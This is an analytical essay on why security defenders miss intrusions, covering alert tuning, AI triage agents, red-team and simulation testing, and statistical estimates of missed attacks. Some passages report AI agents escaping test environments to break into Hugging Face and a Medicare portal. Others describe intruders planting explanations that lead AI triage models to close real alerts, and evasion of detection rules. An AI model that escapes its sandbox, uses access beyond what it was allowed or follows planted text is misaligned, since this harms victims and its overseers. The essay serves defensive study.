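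The tuning was still worthwhile. When Canale allowed only ten false alerts a day, the original rules found no attacks and the tuned ones found 52%. An alert doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to read it, so tuning can help analysts catch more attacks even when it lowers the rules' measured recall.

New types of attack were a bigger problem. The rules Canale tuned detected 85% of attacks of types that existed at the time, but only 22% of attacks of ten types added later. The detection rate of a more complex system, which combined weak signals from linked accounts and machines, fell from 97% to 30%. A team that tested only against familiar attacks would have had little reason to expect either drop.

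Before adding an exclusion, a team can check whether it would have hidden any past alert confirmed as real, but they can't check it against attacks that haven't happened. Suppose every past alert about a backup account copying large amounts of data was a false alarm. Excluding the account would pass the check, but it would also hide the alert if an intruder later took over the account and used it to copy data.

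*The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay. This makes sense because removing one brings back the false alerts immediately but may not reveal an attack for years, if ever. The unnecessary precautions Herley describes accumulate for much the same reason.

Retraining a model on its own alerts can also preserve its blind spots. Suppose there are ten malicious events of one kind and ten of another, and the model flags only the first ten. Labels based on those alerts omit the second ten, so the team measures a recall of 100% when it is actually 50%. If the team treats events without alerts as harmless, retraining teaches the model that the second kind of attack is normal. If the team leaves those events out, the model has no examples of that kind to learn from.

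An attacker might exploit this. Axelsson wrote in 2000 that someone could train a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, raises the same concern about newer systems, which may come to treat an attacker's presence in the network as normal if they keep learning while in use.

### When AI closes the alerts

Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate further. If an AI system closes alerts that no person reads, its mistakes add more unseen misses to those of the detector.

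Suppose the first company uses an AI system that closes 900 of its 1,000 false alerts and five of its 16 true ones. Analysts now receive 111 alerts instead of 1,016, and precision rises from 1.6% to about 10%. The analysts can see both improvements, but they can't see that recall has fallen from 80% to 55%.

Canale measured similar proportions. In one simulation, the detector found 39 of 73 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then closed about 90% of the false alerts, but left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert. A smaller and cheaper Gemini model left 17 with no alert.

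Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, got worse results with an older model, GPT-4.1. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and asked agents to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the work, including having the agent review its own conclusion. The best one wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%. Even so, about 92% of the alerts the best one dismissed were harmless, because most alerts were harmless.

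The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One agent design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But an empty result shows only that that particular search found nothing, perhaps because the agent searched for the wrong thing.

Using several agents doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to miss the same attacks. If the five designs had made their mistakes independently, all five would have missed about nine of the 225 attack alerts, but they all missed 26. Comparing detectors can reveal some attacks that only one of them missed, but a team that assumed their mistakes were independent would underestimate how many attacks were still undetected.

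Better designs reduce the problem a lot. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. Using the same model, it wrongly dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The investigating agent alone did nearly as well on a smaller sample, so much of the improvement may come from how it gathers and interprets evidence. However, almost all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, and the system missed all three alerts from a third kind.

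The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) also did well, missing 14 of 475 real incidents, or about 3%. The paper gives 10 to 15% as typical for experienced analysts under time pressure. But the agent also passed along 85 of 319 false alarms. At that rate, the first company's analysts would still receive about 270 false alerts a day.

People make unseen mistakes in triage too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who correctly recognise 90% of real attacks. When they go from reviewing 12% of alerts to reviewing all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. An AI system should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work.

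*REFINE* (2026) sets a stricter target, letting its agent close alerts only if recall is 100%. Its reasoning is that a missed threat leaves an intrusion under way, while a false alarm left open just stays in the queue. That priority seems sensible, but a team can check the target only on alerts whose true labels it knows. An agent that catches all 300 known attacks in a test could still miss as many as 1% of similar ones. This recall also excludes attacks that never raised an alert.

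Canale instead limited what the model could decide. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, it lost four of 23 attacks.

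Reinforcement learning can also make a triage model worse at catching types of attack that were not in its training, and tests that use only familiar types don't reveal this. Canale trained a small model first on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning. When the training included every type of attack in the test, reinforcement learning cut the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16%. When Canale left ten types out of the training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those types before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% afterwards, across six runs.

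The scoring may explain part of this. The model gained one point for closing a false alert and lost one for closing a real one. It gained half a point for sending a real alert to a person and nothing for sending a false one. If the chance that an alert is real is p, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and passing it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The model probably gives an unfamiliar attack a low chance of being real, so it closes the alert. Canale couldn't confirm this explanation, and a larger penalty for closing real attacks gave mixed results. The experiment also had correct labels for every alert, including those the model closed, which a company training on its own records wouldn't have.

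Intruders can influence triage by writing a plausible explanation into the text that accompanies their activity. Canale tested this with an automated attacker that saw whether the model closed the alert and could then try again. Excluding attacks that the model closed even without an explanation, the smaller Gemini model closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt and still 17% within four. A real intruder usually wouldn't see the model's decision, so the results for repeated attempts are probably a worst case.

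Wrongly closed alerts are easier to find than attacks that never raised an alert. In the example above, the AI system closes 905 alerts a day, five of them real. An analyst who rechecked 50 of these at random each day would find a real one about every four days, provided they recognised it. If they instead checked 50 random events a day from those that raised no alert, finding an attack would take nearly 14 years on average. Rechecking works less well where real attacks are rarer. At the operations centre where only 0.01% of alerts were true attacks, finding one wrongly closed alert would take more than a year and a half with the same error rates.

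### Games with hidden information

A defender still has to decide what to do without knowing what the detector missed. Researchers study such decisions with simple games between an attacker and a defender.

*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who infects one more machine each round. Each infection raises an alert with probability p, and a false alert can occur with probability q. The defender sees only the number of alerts and shuts the network down when it reaches a threshold. The attacker scores a point for each infected machine if they leave before the shutdown, and nothing otherwise.

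The defender sets the threshold at the number of alerts expected by the time the attacker should have caused one. If the attacker's chance of causing an alert in each round, p, is 10%, that takes ten rounds on average. With no false alerts, the threshold is one. If the chance of a false alert in each round, q, is 50%, the chance of any alert is 55% and the threshold rises to five. False alerts therefore give the attacker more time, even though this defender never tires of them.

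Galinkin and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge of the alert count and the settings of the game. Attackers with full knowledge scored 9.5 on average, those with partial knowledge 3.8, and those with none 2.4. The defender never sees the infections and always follows the same threshold rule, so the scores don't measure how much a defender would gain from learning about missed detections.

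In the results, the chance of detecting the attacker's actions mattered much more to the defender than the rate of false alerts, so Galinkin and colleagues think that more false alerts may be acceptable if detection also improves. Axelsson, by contrast, emphasized false alarms out of concern that people would start ignoring the detector. That problem mostly doesn't arise for the game's defender, which counts every alert and never has to investigate one.

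A defender who can't see an attacker may assume the worst. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested the effect of this assumption by training defenders in a simulated network of 50 machines. Some trained against an attacker who could see everything the defender saw, and others against one who could see only the machines they controlled and those next to them. The first group did worse on average. They overreacted to false alerts and used 42% of their actions to restore machines, the action with the largest penalty, compared with 33% for the second group.

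The game's defenders could also scan the network for infections that had raised no alert. Scanning required fewer resources than any other action except doing nothing, but both groups used it only about 3% of the time. They may have found it more effective to secure or restore machines without checking them first. That approach is easier to justify in a simulation than in a company that needs its computers to keep running.

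Both groups also had feedback that real defenders lack. They trained over 3,000 games, and the reward at the end of each one showed whether they had won or lost. A company whose detector misses an intrusion doesn't learn of the miss unless something else reveals the intrusion.

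## How missed intrusions come to light

Many of the intrusions that a company's detectors miss come to light eventually. An employee may notice an account that nobody remembers creating, the police may find the company's files on a criminal's server, or the intruder may write to demand money. How long discovery takes and who makes it show how much defenders lack a signal that they have failed.

The newest large set of figures comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The table shows who first revealed the intrusion, with separate figures for ransomware, in which attackers typically scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. The 2024 figure for attackers was calculated by subtracting the other two figures from the total.

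| Who revealed the intrusion | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Nearly half of the victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion from somebody else, down from 57% the year before. Ransomware cases lower the outsiders' share. If attackers announced themselves almost only in ransomware cases, then ransomware made up about a third of all cases (14/44), and outsiders told the victim in about 43% of the rest.

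The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. According to longform.social, the overall median was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them. Outsiders may come across the better-hidden intrusions, so the gap doesn't prove that waiting to be told delays discovery by 16 days.

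Mandiant sells investigations and staged attacks, so its report's advice that readers commission staged attacks and watch more of their systems deserves some caution. For the percentages, I worry less about this commercial interest than about who hires Mandiant. Companies that catch an intruder within an hour probably don't need an outside investigator, and companies that never notice an intruder have no reason to ask for an investigation.

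### What dwell time leaves out

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody finds. If a third of intrusions were never found, the median for all intrusions would be the time by which three-quarters of the rest had been found, which could be much longer than 14 days. If more than half were never found, the median would be undefined.

This also makes changes in dwell time hard to interpret. If a company starts searching its older systems and discovers a spy who has been there for a year, its average dwell time goes up even though its defences have improved. Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean workers. The median would rise whether more of these intruders got in or investigators got better at finding them.

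Ransomware lowers dwell time because the attacker eventually has to tell the victim. If ransomware gangs start demanding money after five days instead of ten, dwell time falls even if defenders are no better at noticing them. The demand clearly shows the defender that it missed the intrusion, but it usually arrives after the damage is done.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 came to light in very different ways. In July, agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

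Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through its security records, and that a combination of signals in those records exposed the intrusion. Accounts differ on exactly when this happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after detection, which would mean that Hugging Face noticed almost as soon as the agents arrived. Hugging Face's post, from Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". On either account, the agents were in its production systems for about two days.

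OpenAI took longer to find out. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked a server in its own test environment. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

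The victim knew about the break-in a week before the company whose agents had carried it out. The agents could check whether each step had worked, but that information didn't reach the people responsible for them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

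Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident also prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. One company's alert in July therefore led indirectly to the discovery of a June break-in at an Australian government agency.

Services Australia heard about the Medicare break-in twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI had no record of the break-in for about the first eight weeks, and it spent the other four completing its investigation. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better detection would have shortened only the initial eight-week delay.

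Services Australia runs a security operations centre around the clock. Yet Information Age's timeline, which draws on emails and messages that the government released, includes no alert from the agency's own monitoring between the break-in and OpenAI's email. Those messages might not mention an alert that nobody followed up. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and staff spent their first days checking that the flaw was real, which they confirmed on 15 September.

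If a criminal had used the same flaw, Services Australia might still not know about the break-in, because a criminal would have been very unlikely to review old records, find it and email the agency.

The outcomes probably differed partly because of how much the agents did. Investigators counted 17,613 actions in the Hugging Face campaign, while the Medicare agent got in and retrieved data within about an hour. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alert, 50 actions would have about a 5% chance of raising at least one, and 17,613 would be practically certain to. A defender who misses the break-in can therefore still detect the intruder through later actions.

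An intruder's actions aren't independent chances of detection, though. Mandiant found that some long-lasting intruders work from devices that can't run the usual monitoring software, where a thousand actions may be no more visible than one. Detection also depends on someone reading the alerts. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

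Martin reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Google's Gemini breached three companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. These happened because a mistake in the test setup had connected the models to the internet.

The developers announced these break-ins, but they didn't necessarily notice them first. OpenAI also announced the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had noticed first. We can tell whether a case supports the premise about defenders only if we know when the intruder got in, who noticed and when. The two OpenAI cases have detailed public timelines, and one supports the premise while the other counts against it.

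These incidents aren't a random sample of attacks by AI agents either. They involved developers that keep extensive records of what their models do and chose to publish what they found. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but a criminal would often try to hide.

According to Martin, the models got in by basic means in most of the cases, such as reusing exposed credentials. The cases are therefore poor evidence about sophisticated attacks, but basic methods may still be hard to detect, because an intruder who logs in with a real password looks much like the employee who owns it. Mandiant found that intruders who stayed hidden for more than a year also preferred legitimate credentials.

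### What the delay does to learning

Because Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, it still had the records. It gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face used the log to work out which credentials the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy. By the time it announced the attack, it had closed the flaws that let the attacking agents in.

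At the other extreme are intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network. Mandiant found that these lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep records for 90 days. When it discovered an average case, a company that kept records for 90 days would have lost those from the first 303 days, including the break-in. It couldn't tell how the intruder got in, or which detection rule had failed or was missing. Some intruders also delete records.

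A 90-day policy would also be too short for most espionage cases, because their median dwell time is 122 days. It would barely have been enough for the Medicare break-in. If Services Australia had kept records for 90 days, the records from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

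Even with complete records, the lessons of a missed intrusion may be out of date. The company may have rewritten its rules since the break-in, and attackers may have switched tools. BEACON was the malware that Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, but it fell to fourth place in 2025. A team that spent 2025 improving its detection of BEACON because of earlier missed intrusions was focusing on malware that made up a shrinking share of the threat.

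An exploit developer waits minutes for a test result. At ten minutes per test, one machine can run about 2,000 tests in a row, each building on the last, in the 14 days it might take a defender to learn of one missed intrusion. If the defender takes 122 days, the machine can run more than 17,000.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, who can also learn from other companies' break-ins. An investigator who sees hundreds of cases a year can turn each one into a rule that protects many customers, and defenders can stage attacks on themselves instead of waiting for real ones. But even the first company to discover a new technique may do so months after attackers began using it, and sharing what it learned doesn't shorten that initial delay.

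Attackers have also become faster at using the access they gain. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time after a break-in before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who sets aside a minor alert to check later may by then face a different and more dangerous intruder.

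### Whether AI-enabled attacks have increased

If AI helped attackers as much as the argument implies, there should be more attacks. Martin reported in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed such a rise, but in November the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agent software written for authorised security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

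The NCSC also found that these attacks used no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents were noisy and so easy to detect. These findings cover only the attacks that people noticed. If some attackers were using quieter agents, fewer of their attacks would have come to the NCSC's attention. The agency warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection.

The objection therefore holds only in a milder form, that nobody has observed a rise in quiet, sophisticated attacks by AI. The dwell times give a rough idea of how reassuring that is. If attacks had begun in late June, about 90 days before Martin's September article, victims would have found most of the ordinary intrusions they would ever find by the time it appeared, because the median dwell time for those is 14 days. They would have found fewer than half of the espionage cases, which have a median of 122 days. The lack of reports was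 reasonable evidence against a large wave of ordinary crime, but much weaker evidence about spying.

The public learned of the Medicare break-in, for example, three months after it happened, in the week that Martin's article appeared on 22 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement two days later.

The silence is some evidence against a rise in hidden attacks, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of them. Suppose someone thinks there's a 50% chance that quiet AI attacks have doubled, and that the chance of reports having risen by now is 60% if they have and 10% if they haven't. When reports don't rise, the chance that attacks have doubled falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%.

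If the attacks are so well hidden that a real doubling would have only a 20% chance of showing up in reports, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%. The harder the attacks are to detect, the less the silence lowers the estimate, but silence never raises it above 50% as long as a real increase makes reports more likely. Anyone who believes that quiet AI attacks are already common needs other evidence, such as an agent's records found on a seized server.

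The 60% and 20% are invented, and in practice the dispute is mostly about that number. It depends on what share of quiet attacks defenders would notice, which they can't work out from the attacks they have already found.

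## Measuring misses by planting attacks

Defenders can attack their own systems to estimate what share of attacks they miss. If a company's testers carry out 50 harmless imitations of real attacks and 40 of them raise alerts, the company's recall for attacks of that kind is about 80%. Nobody has to search the unflagged records for the other 10, because the testers know what they did and when. This is the main objection to the premise that defenders can't see the attacks their detection misses.

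Planting attacks would quickly distinguish the two companies that each get 16 true alerts a day. If each plants 50 attacks, the first should catch about 40 and the second about 20. Allowing for chance, those results would put the first company's recall at roughly 70% to 90% and the second's at 25% to 55%. Inspecting random unflagged events would take most of a year to show the same difference. Each company could also estimate its daily number of malicious events by dividing its 16 true alerts by its recall, which gives 20 for the first and 40 for the second.

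That division works only if the detector catches real attacks about as often as planted ones. How likely this is depends partly on how the company plants the test attacks.

A red team is a group of authorised attackers who pursue a goal, such as reaching a payroll database, usually without most of the staff knowing. The exercise tests people and procedures as well as software, because somebody has to read an alert and act on it. In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, the attackers tell the defenders what they did, and the two groups look for the traces together. The defenders can learn why no detection rule fired, but since they know where to look, they don't learn whether anyone would have noticed on an ordinary day. Automated attack simulation software runs a library of scripted attacker actions and checks whether the company's tools blocked each one, recorded it or raised an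 alert. It can run far more tests than a red team, but it mostly doesn't test how people respond.

### Red teams that nobody stopped

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests for organisations that ask for them and occasionally publishes the results. As CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains, the team simulates a malicious operation to assess how well the organisation detects and responds to it.

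In 2022, a CISA team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The team got in by sending tailored emails to seven people, two of whom fell for them, and eventually reached computers next to the operator's most sensitive systems. It then stopped hiding and tried to provoke a response. CISA (2023) reported that the operator noticed nothing in either phase, despite having mature security. The second phase is more worrying because it suggests that something is wrong with the monitoring, whereas the operator may have missed the first phase only because the team was good at hiding.

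CISA got a similar result in 2023 when it tested a federal agency without notice. The team first imitated a foreign intelligence service, then switched to a wider range of tools to attract attention. The agency's defenders didn't detect the team at any point in this phase. A bug in the team's software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous network traffic in one afternoon, which the agency's tools didn't flag as unusual.

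The team then spent three months working with the defenders. According to CISA, they reviewed existing detection steps to see how the attacks had got past them, and the team proposed new rules based on an intruder's behaviour instead of known file names and addresses. They also had to separate the team's traces from other odd activity, which might have come from a real intruder. Planted attacks can make the records harder to read, so testers need to keep a careful log of their own actions.

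The newest results come from two tests that CISA ran at the same time with similar methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water organisation isolated the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. A government organisation never responded, and the red team reached its sensitive systems and cloud resources.

The government organisation's tools had raised alerts, though. The red team, which was reading the security staff's email, could see low- and medium-severity alerts arriving. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), thousands of false alerts, many with higher severity ratings, hid the real ones. Analysts dismissed one real alert as a false positive after failing to work out who owned the affected server. Without the test, it would probably have stayed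 recorded as a false positive.

The water organisation's defenders noticed the red team's first emails, but that didn't show how well they would detect the later stages of an attack. To test this, the organisation's IT contacts gave the team access to a machine, as if the emails had gone unnoticed. The team reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources before the defenders caught it again, at a server bordering the industrial control network.

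Nobody stopped the red team in three of these four tests, but that isn't an estimate of how often red teams go unstopped in general, because all the organisations except the federal agency had asked to be tested and CISA rarely publishes its results. A single campaign is also weak statistical evidence about one organisation, since a defender who catches 95% of such campaigns will still miss one in 20. Red-team reports are most useful for showing why a particular defence failed.

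### What automated simulation counts

Simulation software can run attacks in large numbers, which red teams can't. Picus, which sells such software, published the newest large dataset, covering more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems between January and June 2026. According to *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026), the customers' tools prevented 69% of the attacks, recorded 58% and raised an alert on only 14%.

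These figures come from Picus Security, a vendor that benefits if they worry people. The headline of its *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) gives the much lower prevention rate for actions that simulate an intruder who already has access. Its customers may also be unusual, since they had already decided to pay for testing.

The 14% also isn't recall in the usual sense, because a company may not need an alert for an attack that its tools have already stopped. SafeBreach's *State of the Breach Report* (2026), from another simulation vendor, avoids this problem by classifying every simulated attack as prevented, detected or missed. Picus's figures give only a range for the share missed. If all the percentages are shares of the same simulations, 31% of attacks got through and at most 14% both got through and raised an alert. That leaves between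 17% and 31% that the tools neither stopped nor flagged, which is at least half of the attacks that got through.

The gap between recording and alerting is easier to interpret, because an attack has to leave a record before a rule can match it. About 44% of the simulated attacks therefore left a record but raised no alert. Picus attributes 49% of the rule failures it found to performance problems, up from 24% the year before, and 41% to problems with collecting records. A team would have trouble noticing either kind in daily work, because a rule that has stopped working raises no alerts, just like a rule with nothing to find.

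Even if each action has a low chance of triggering an alert, an intruder who takes many actions may still be caught, depending on which actions they take. Picus found that tools stopped about 90% of attempts to move between machines by one common method, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect files. An intruder who mostly takes actions that rarely trigger alerts may take hundreds of them without much risk of being caught.

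### Small changes to known attacks

Scripted attacks usually copy attacks that somebody has already described, and detection rules are often based on the same descriptions. A company that tests its rules this way may therefore get a much better result than it would against an attacker who does something slightly different.

Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how much small changes to a command affect whether it is detected. They took 292 rules covering programs starting on Windows computers from Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. For each rule, they tried to carry out the malicious action it described and checked that the rule fired. They then looked for another way to write the same command, such as by reordering its parts, that had the same effect without setting off the rule.

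They could completely evade 110 of the rules and partly evade another 19, or 44% in total. The true share may be higher, because they suspected another 51 rules were evadable but couldn't confirm it, often because they didn't have the relevant software. Testing the 129 confirmed rules with the original attacks would have shown them working.

Another 12 rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to detect. Planting one attack is enough to reveal that kind of fault, and probably no other check takes less effort.

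The collection dates from February 2021 and volunteers revise it constantly, so the exact share has probably changed. Uetz and colleagues argue that the problem will persist, because nobody can write a fixed pattern for every variation of a command. Attackers can also download public rules and test their commands against them in private, which gives them some of the feedback they usually lack about whether they would be detected.

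Uetz and colleagues then used their altered attacks to test a remedy. They trained a model to classify events by whether they looked more like the rules' patterns or a company's normal activity. Because the model was trained on the rules, it needed no examples of real intrusions. On four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of 512 altered attacks with no false alerts. But the team wrote all the altered attacks, using five kinds of change, and a real attacker might use other kinds.

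Security companies also make claims about detection without planting attacks. They often advertise how much of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, their products cover. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. Without the rules for low and medium risks, whose alerts busy analysts are less likely to look at, coverage fell to about 25%.

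Here a product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules is labelled with that technique. Roughly one covered technique in ten had exactly one rule. Virkud and colleagues also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as particular malicious programs, and found that companies often gave different labels to rules for the same behaviour. Two products that cover the same technique may therefore detect different attacks.

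Full coverage isn't a sensible goal. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and Virkud and colleagues found good reasons for many of these gaps. Some techniques happen outside the company's network, and others look so much like normal work that a rule would mostly produce false alerts.

MITRE also tests products by running staged attacks against them. *Decoding the MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that products had become much better at these tests over the years. But how well they detected a given technique varied greatly from one evaluation to the next, since attackers can carry out the same technique in very different ways. A planted attack therefore tests only one way of using a technique, and a product that detects it may miss others.

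### What sixty caught attacks prove

A company that plants 60 attacks and catches all of them could still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is m and each attack is an independent test, the chance of catching all n attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so 5% is about the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly 3/n when there are no misses.

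| Planted attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A few misses raise the upper bound quickly. If the company misses 3 of the 60 planted attacks, its best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 12%.

The attacks also have to be different enough to count as separate tests. Suppose the 60 attacks are six attacks repeated ten times each, and the detector always catches or always misses a given attack. The company then has only six tests, and the upper bound is 39%. Repetition also limits the precision of the 338 million simulations. They leave almost no sampling error for the scripts that Picus ran, but running a script again adds little information about attacks that aren't in the library.

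The bound applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If 30% of real attacks are of another kind, and the company knows nothing about how well it detects them, the upper bound on its overall miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 34%. Planting another thousand attacks of the same kind as before would lower it only to about 30%.

The difference can be large. In Canale's simulated network, tuned rules caught 85% of familiar attacks but only 22% of newer types. At those rates, if a quarter of a company's attackers used newer types, a team that tested only familiar ones would estimate a miss rate of 15% when the true rate was about 31%.

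Planted and real attacks can differ for other reasons too. A red team works to a deadline and mustn't do real damage, while an intruder may have a year. Staff may realise that a test is under way. Sellers of detection software have a reason to prepare for the tests customers will see, and Virkud and colleagues found 12 companies advertising their results in MITRE's evaluations. These differences can make the defender look better, but a professional red team may also be much more careful than an ordinary criminal, which would make the defender look worse.

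### Estimating misses from two methods

A company can also estimate how many real intrusions it has missed by comparing what two detection methods find. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one method finds 30 intrusions and another finds 20, including 10 that the first also found. The second method found 10 of the first method's 30, so it seems to find about a third of all intrusions. If its 20 finds are a third of the total, there are about 60 intrusions (30 × 20 / 10). Together the methods found 40 different intrusions, leaving about 20 that neither found.

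The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to nearly 80.

The main assumption is that the second method is no more likely to find the intrusions the first method found than the ones it missed. This often fails, because some intrusions are easier to find by any method. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. The first method finds 24 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones. The second finds 16 easy and 4 hard. If their finds are independent within each group, they will have about 10 in common. The counts are again 30, 20 and 10, and the estimate is again 60, but the two methods together have now missed 60 intrusions instead of 20.

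This kind of error is likely, since the agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to miss the same attacks. If the methods tend to miss the same attacks, the capture-recapture figure is best read as a rough minimum, like a Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing.

The estimate can instead be too high if the methods look in different places. If one watches laptops and the other watches network equipment, they will find few of the same attacks even when both work well. A company can check for both problems by planting attacks and counting how many get past both methods. It can also choose methods that fail for different reasons, such as detection rules and decoys.

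### Attacks written by AI agents

Uetz and colleagues tested only one type of rule, partly because finding each evasion by hand took so much work. AI agents could probably do much of this work, because software can check each attempt quickly and reliably. The agent runs an altered attack on a test machine, and the software confirms that the attack still has its effect and then looks for an alert. Heelan's agents followed a similar procedure to write exploits. By planting their own attacks, defenders turn part of detection into a checkable task, which is the kind AI should be good at according to the argument.

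Both checks are necessary. Suppose an agent writes 100 altered attacks, of which 30 no longer work and raise no alert. The other 70 still work, but 10 of them also raise no alert. A team that only counted alerts would report a miss rate of 40%, but the rate for working attacks is 10 in 70, or about 14%. The team might spend weeks writing rules for attacks that don't work.

Agents can produce many attacks with little effort, but the attacks won't necessarily be varied. A thousand attacks based on ten ideas are closer to ten tests than to a thousand. Boyi Wei and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing in a model they trained for too long on its own successes. Using several different models may help, since the models Kim and colleagues tested in Windows often found different bugs.

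AI-written attacks may become more realistic because more real attackers are using AI. Martin reported that some attackers already use agent software written for authorised security testing, and a defender can run the same software. I expect this to help most against ordinary criminals. The agents the NCSC saw were noisy and easy to detect, so a company that copied them wouldn't learn how well it would detect quieter ones.

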